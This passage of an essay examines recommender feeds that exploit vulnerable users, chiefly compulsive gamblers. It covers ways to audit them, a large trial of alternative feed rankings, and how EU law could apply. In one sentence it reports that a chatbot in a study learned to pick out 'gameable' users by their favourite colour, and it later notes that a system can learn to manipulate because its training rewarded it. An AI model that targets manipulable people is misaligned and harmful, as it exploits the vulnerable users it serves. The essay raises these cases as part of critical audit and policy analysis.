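In the remaining test, the auditor feeds a neural network the records of people with and without the trait, then checks whether the activity of its internal layers is enough to tell the two groups apart. If it is, the network represents the trait or something closely correlated with it. Strümke and colleagues infer that a network uses the trait if the representation appears in a late layer or in all layers. This is plausible, but networks can carry information that has little effect on their output. A stronger check would be to remove the pattern of activity that represents the trait and see whether the recommendations change, much as Kirk and colleagues added and subtracted a pattern for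 warmth in a chatbot.

### The data an audit needs

Most of these tests require the auditor to know which users are vulnerable. Strümke and colleagues think that collecting and storing this information is too risky, even to protect people. They suggest research on synthetic data instead, using invented users based on psychological descriptions. But invented gamblers would show only the signs that psychologists already know about. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to identify gameable users by their favourite colour, a sign that psychologists would not have listed.

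Anyone who obtains a detector can use it to find vulnerable people. Strümke and colleagues ask who should be trusted to build one, and whether the finished model would count as sensitive information. But they think the greater danger is that commercial models may already be detecting vulnerable people, by accident or in secret.

Murch and colleagues showed that such detectors are feasible, at least for gambling. But a detector's mistakes would make exploitation look milder than it is. Suppose a feed shows casino videos to all 20 compulsive gamblers among 1,000 users, and to 5% of the others. A detector with the accuracy assumed earlier for a betting site would flag 16 of the gamblers and 196 other people. The auditor would find that casino videos reached about 12% of the flagged users and 5% of the rest. A company could easily explain that gap as a difference in taste, even though the feed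 had shown the videos to every compulsive gambler.

Strümke and colleagues did not run their tests because they had no suitable data. In 2025, Pecher and colleagues compared how TikTok treated bots with different interests. This resembles the comparison of groups, although an interest such as flat-earth belief is not a vulnerability in itself. The check of behavioural logs proposed by George and colleagues examines users' behaviour without inspecting the model.

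Outsiders also can't inspect the inner workings of a commercial model. Strümke and colleagues conclude that only regulators can demand the necessary access, and that lawmakers would have to keep a list of vulnerabilities to test for, since the relevant ones depend on the setting. For example, low impulse control matters in a game's shop but hardly at all when someone is browsing cookery videos.

### Five alternative rankings

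A company can change its ranking without finding out who is vulnerable. Milli and colleagues' feed based on stated preferences and the less extreme feed on Bluesky both did this. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test, with 9,386 American adults between September 2024 and February 2025.

Participants installed a browser extension that sent the posts on their Facebook, X and Reddit pages to the researchers' server, which returned an altered feed. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking. Everyone's posts spent the same half second on the server, so slower pages could not explain any difference. The other participants each got one of five rankings:

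- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if Google's classifiers found qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning in them.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved items down for insults, attacks on people's identity, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that GPT-4o judged politically surprising, such as news that Texas was producing more solar power than California.
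- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about politics and society with others on such subjects that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to about 15% of the feed.

The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a result that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.05). "Experience" combines questions such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world.

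| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

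Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). Wellbeing did not change (−0.003 SD), and an effect larger than about 0.04 SD in either direction is unlikely. People's reported experience got slightly worse. Stray and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar accounts, unpleasant news or challenges to people's views may have put them off. Unfamiliar accounts can't be the whole reason, because Diverse Approval also added them and had no detectable effect on experience.

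Stray and colleagues report that the alternative rankings together lowered daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants spent only about 5.5, 1.8 and 3 minutes a day on these sites on a computer, so these are changes of roughly 7%, 11% and 11%. But the combined figures may describe only the two bridging rankings, because they are almost identical to the figures for those two alone. A plain average of all five rankings' effects on X would be about +0.13 minutes, compared with the reported +0.32.

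It still seems that a platform can make its feed less hostile without losing much engagement, though the loss seems to depend on the platform and the method. It is unclear whether the extra minutes on X were good for users, since none of the rankings detectably improved the experience people reported.

### What 0.03 standard deviations means

The effect on any one person's polarisation is negligible. Participants rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other one on a 100-point scale, and the alternative rankings narrowed that gap by 1.5 points, a result that, taken alone, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If polarisation follows a bell curve, a random participant who saw the alternative rankings would be less polarised than a random participant from the control group 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings had no effect.

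Suppose 5% of adults exceed a certain level of hostility. If everyone's hostility fell by the same 0.027 standard deviations, about 4.7% would exceed that level, or some 270,000 fewer people in a country of 100 million adults. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points to two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Both comparisons assume that everyone, including the most hostile people, would change as much as the average participant did.

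The true effect of such a change could be larger, because the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and couldn't change what politicians and journalists chose to post. The result is also open to doubt, because the researchers had registered ten main outcomes, which made a significant result by chance more likely, and only about 40% of participants answered the final survey. But people dropped out at similar rates in every group, and all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction.

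The trial is much weaker evidence about individual exploitation. None of the rankings took users' personal vulnerabilities into account, and a classifier that penalises insults would not demote a cheerful casino video. An average could also hide a large effect on a few people. A company that wanted to protect gamblers would have to build a ranking for that purpose and measure the result among gamblers.

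### Article 5 applied to a gambling feed

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI practices since 2 February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or particular social or economic circumstances. Another covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

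The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list four conditions for the ban on exploitation to apply. All four must hold, and there must be a plausible causal link between them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because the penalties are high. None of the guidelines' examples of exploitation concerns gambling.

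The first condition is that a company has put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it. A feed ranked by machine learning would easily meet this condition.

The system must then exploit a vulnerability that comes from belonging to one of the named groups, which is hard to show for a gambling feed. Gambling disorder is a recognised mental disorder, so a lawyer could argue that it is a disability. But the definition of disability requires a long-term impairment that hinders someone from taking part in society, and many compulsive gamblers have no diagnosis. The European Commission accepts that heavy debt may count as an economic situation, but the Act requires the vulnerability to result from that situation, and a gambler's craving often causes the debt.

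The company's knowledge could matter too. The Commission says a system that inadvertently harms poor people more because of biased data does not automatically exploit them. It takes a different view if the company knows its system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to do serious harm, but fails to correct it. A company might therefore be safer if it never checks for these problems, as in the British gambling cases.

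The exploitation must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. An authority doesn't have to prove intent, and a likely effect is enough, so its task is easier than showing how much more RTM gambled because of Sky's emails. It would still need evidence that the feed can change what gamblers do. The best source would be the company's own A/B tests, if the company analysed heavy gamblers separately.

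Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Ruinous gambling losses would surely qualify. But users place their bets on another company's site, so the authority would have to connect the videos to the losses and show that the feed's owner could have foreseen them. That connection is much more direct if the feed carries advertisements for bookmakers. Without any losses, an extra hour of casino videos a day might not count as significant harm.

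The ban on manipulative techniques doesn't depend on which group a person belongs to. It can cover a system that learned to manipulate by itself, for example because its training rewarded manipulation. It can also cover people who notice the influence but can't resist it, as would be true of RTM, who kept gambling although he knew he was heading for ruin. It is unclear whether putting a video at the top of a feed counts as a manipulative technique. The Commission treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users can set preferences and controls. It also exempts incidental manipulation if the company took proper precautions.

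National market surveillance authorities enforce these bans, and anyone can complain to them. Unlike academic auditors, these authorities have the legal power to investigate, so they could run the tests that Strümke and colleagues describe. But to show that a feed treats gamblers differently, they would also have to find out which users are gamblers.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that could fit the gambling feed better. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would replace the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force.

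The proposal defines vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act. Besides age and disability, it includes any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which could cover an undiagnosed gambling compulsion. It would ban online interfaces likely to manipulate consumers, and EU consumer law does not require the harm to be significant. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases.

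The rules on personalised advertising are narrower. They would ban profiling-based advertisements aimed at people the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors, and targeting based on sensitive data such as health records. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the article on advertising does not contain one. A model could infer a gambling problem from someone's clicks without using health records, so advertising targeted this way might escape the rule on sensitive data.

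The proposal also deals with compulsive use more directly than earlier EU law, under which the Commission had to base its findings against TikTok and Meta on general duties to manage risk. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) report in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would let users turn off addictive features and stop minors from buying loot boxes, which are game purchases with random contents.

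Campaigners and academics have already criticised the proposal. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of it but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. She is an adviser at European Digital Rights, a campaign group that had pushed for stronger rules. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, question the proposal's scope and coherence.

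The evidence on off switches is mixed. Optional time limits helped people cut down in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, but surveys had guided them through setting the limits. RTM ticked every box that let Sky keep sending him offers, and he would probably have left an addictive feature on.

The impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each person in the EU. The estimate depends heavily on how the Commission values time spent scrolling, because people enjoy some of that time.

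### Free expression and user choice

Choosing what to show people resembles a newspaper editor's work, and platforms have argued in American courts that it deserves the same protection. Judge Davila was unconvinced that this protection applies when the choice merely follows predicted clicks. The argument is stronger against a ranking that promotes particular social values. A classifier that ranks moral outrage lower could bury an angry post by someone who has exposed real abuse. Challenging Stereotypes excluded strongly partisan posts from those it could add, so its designers decided in advance how partisan an added post could be.

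Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such designs raise serious ethical and political questions, and say they want to make conflict constructive without removing it. Their participants had agreed to take part, but a company that imposed one of these rankings on everyone would need a better justification than a change of 0.03 standard deviations, and a government that required one would need a much better justification. Article 5 is easier to defend on this point because it does not tell platforms which opinions to favour.

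The objection from user choice applies to gambling more than to politics. Many adults enjoy casino videos and never lose more than they can afford. In the earlier example, a platform that removed these videos for everyone its detector flagged would take them away from 212 people, 196 of whom have no gambling problem. It would also have guessed at the mental health of all 212. But leaving the feed alone also overrides user choice, because the feed follows a prediction of what someone will click instead of what they would choose on reflection.

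A platform could avoid some of this conflict by letting people exclude gambling content in advance and making the exclusion slow to reverse. This would need no detector or diagnosis, and people who like the videos could keep watching them. It would not help a gambler who does not yet want to stop.
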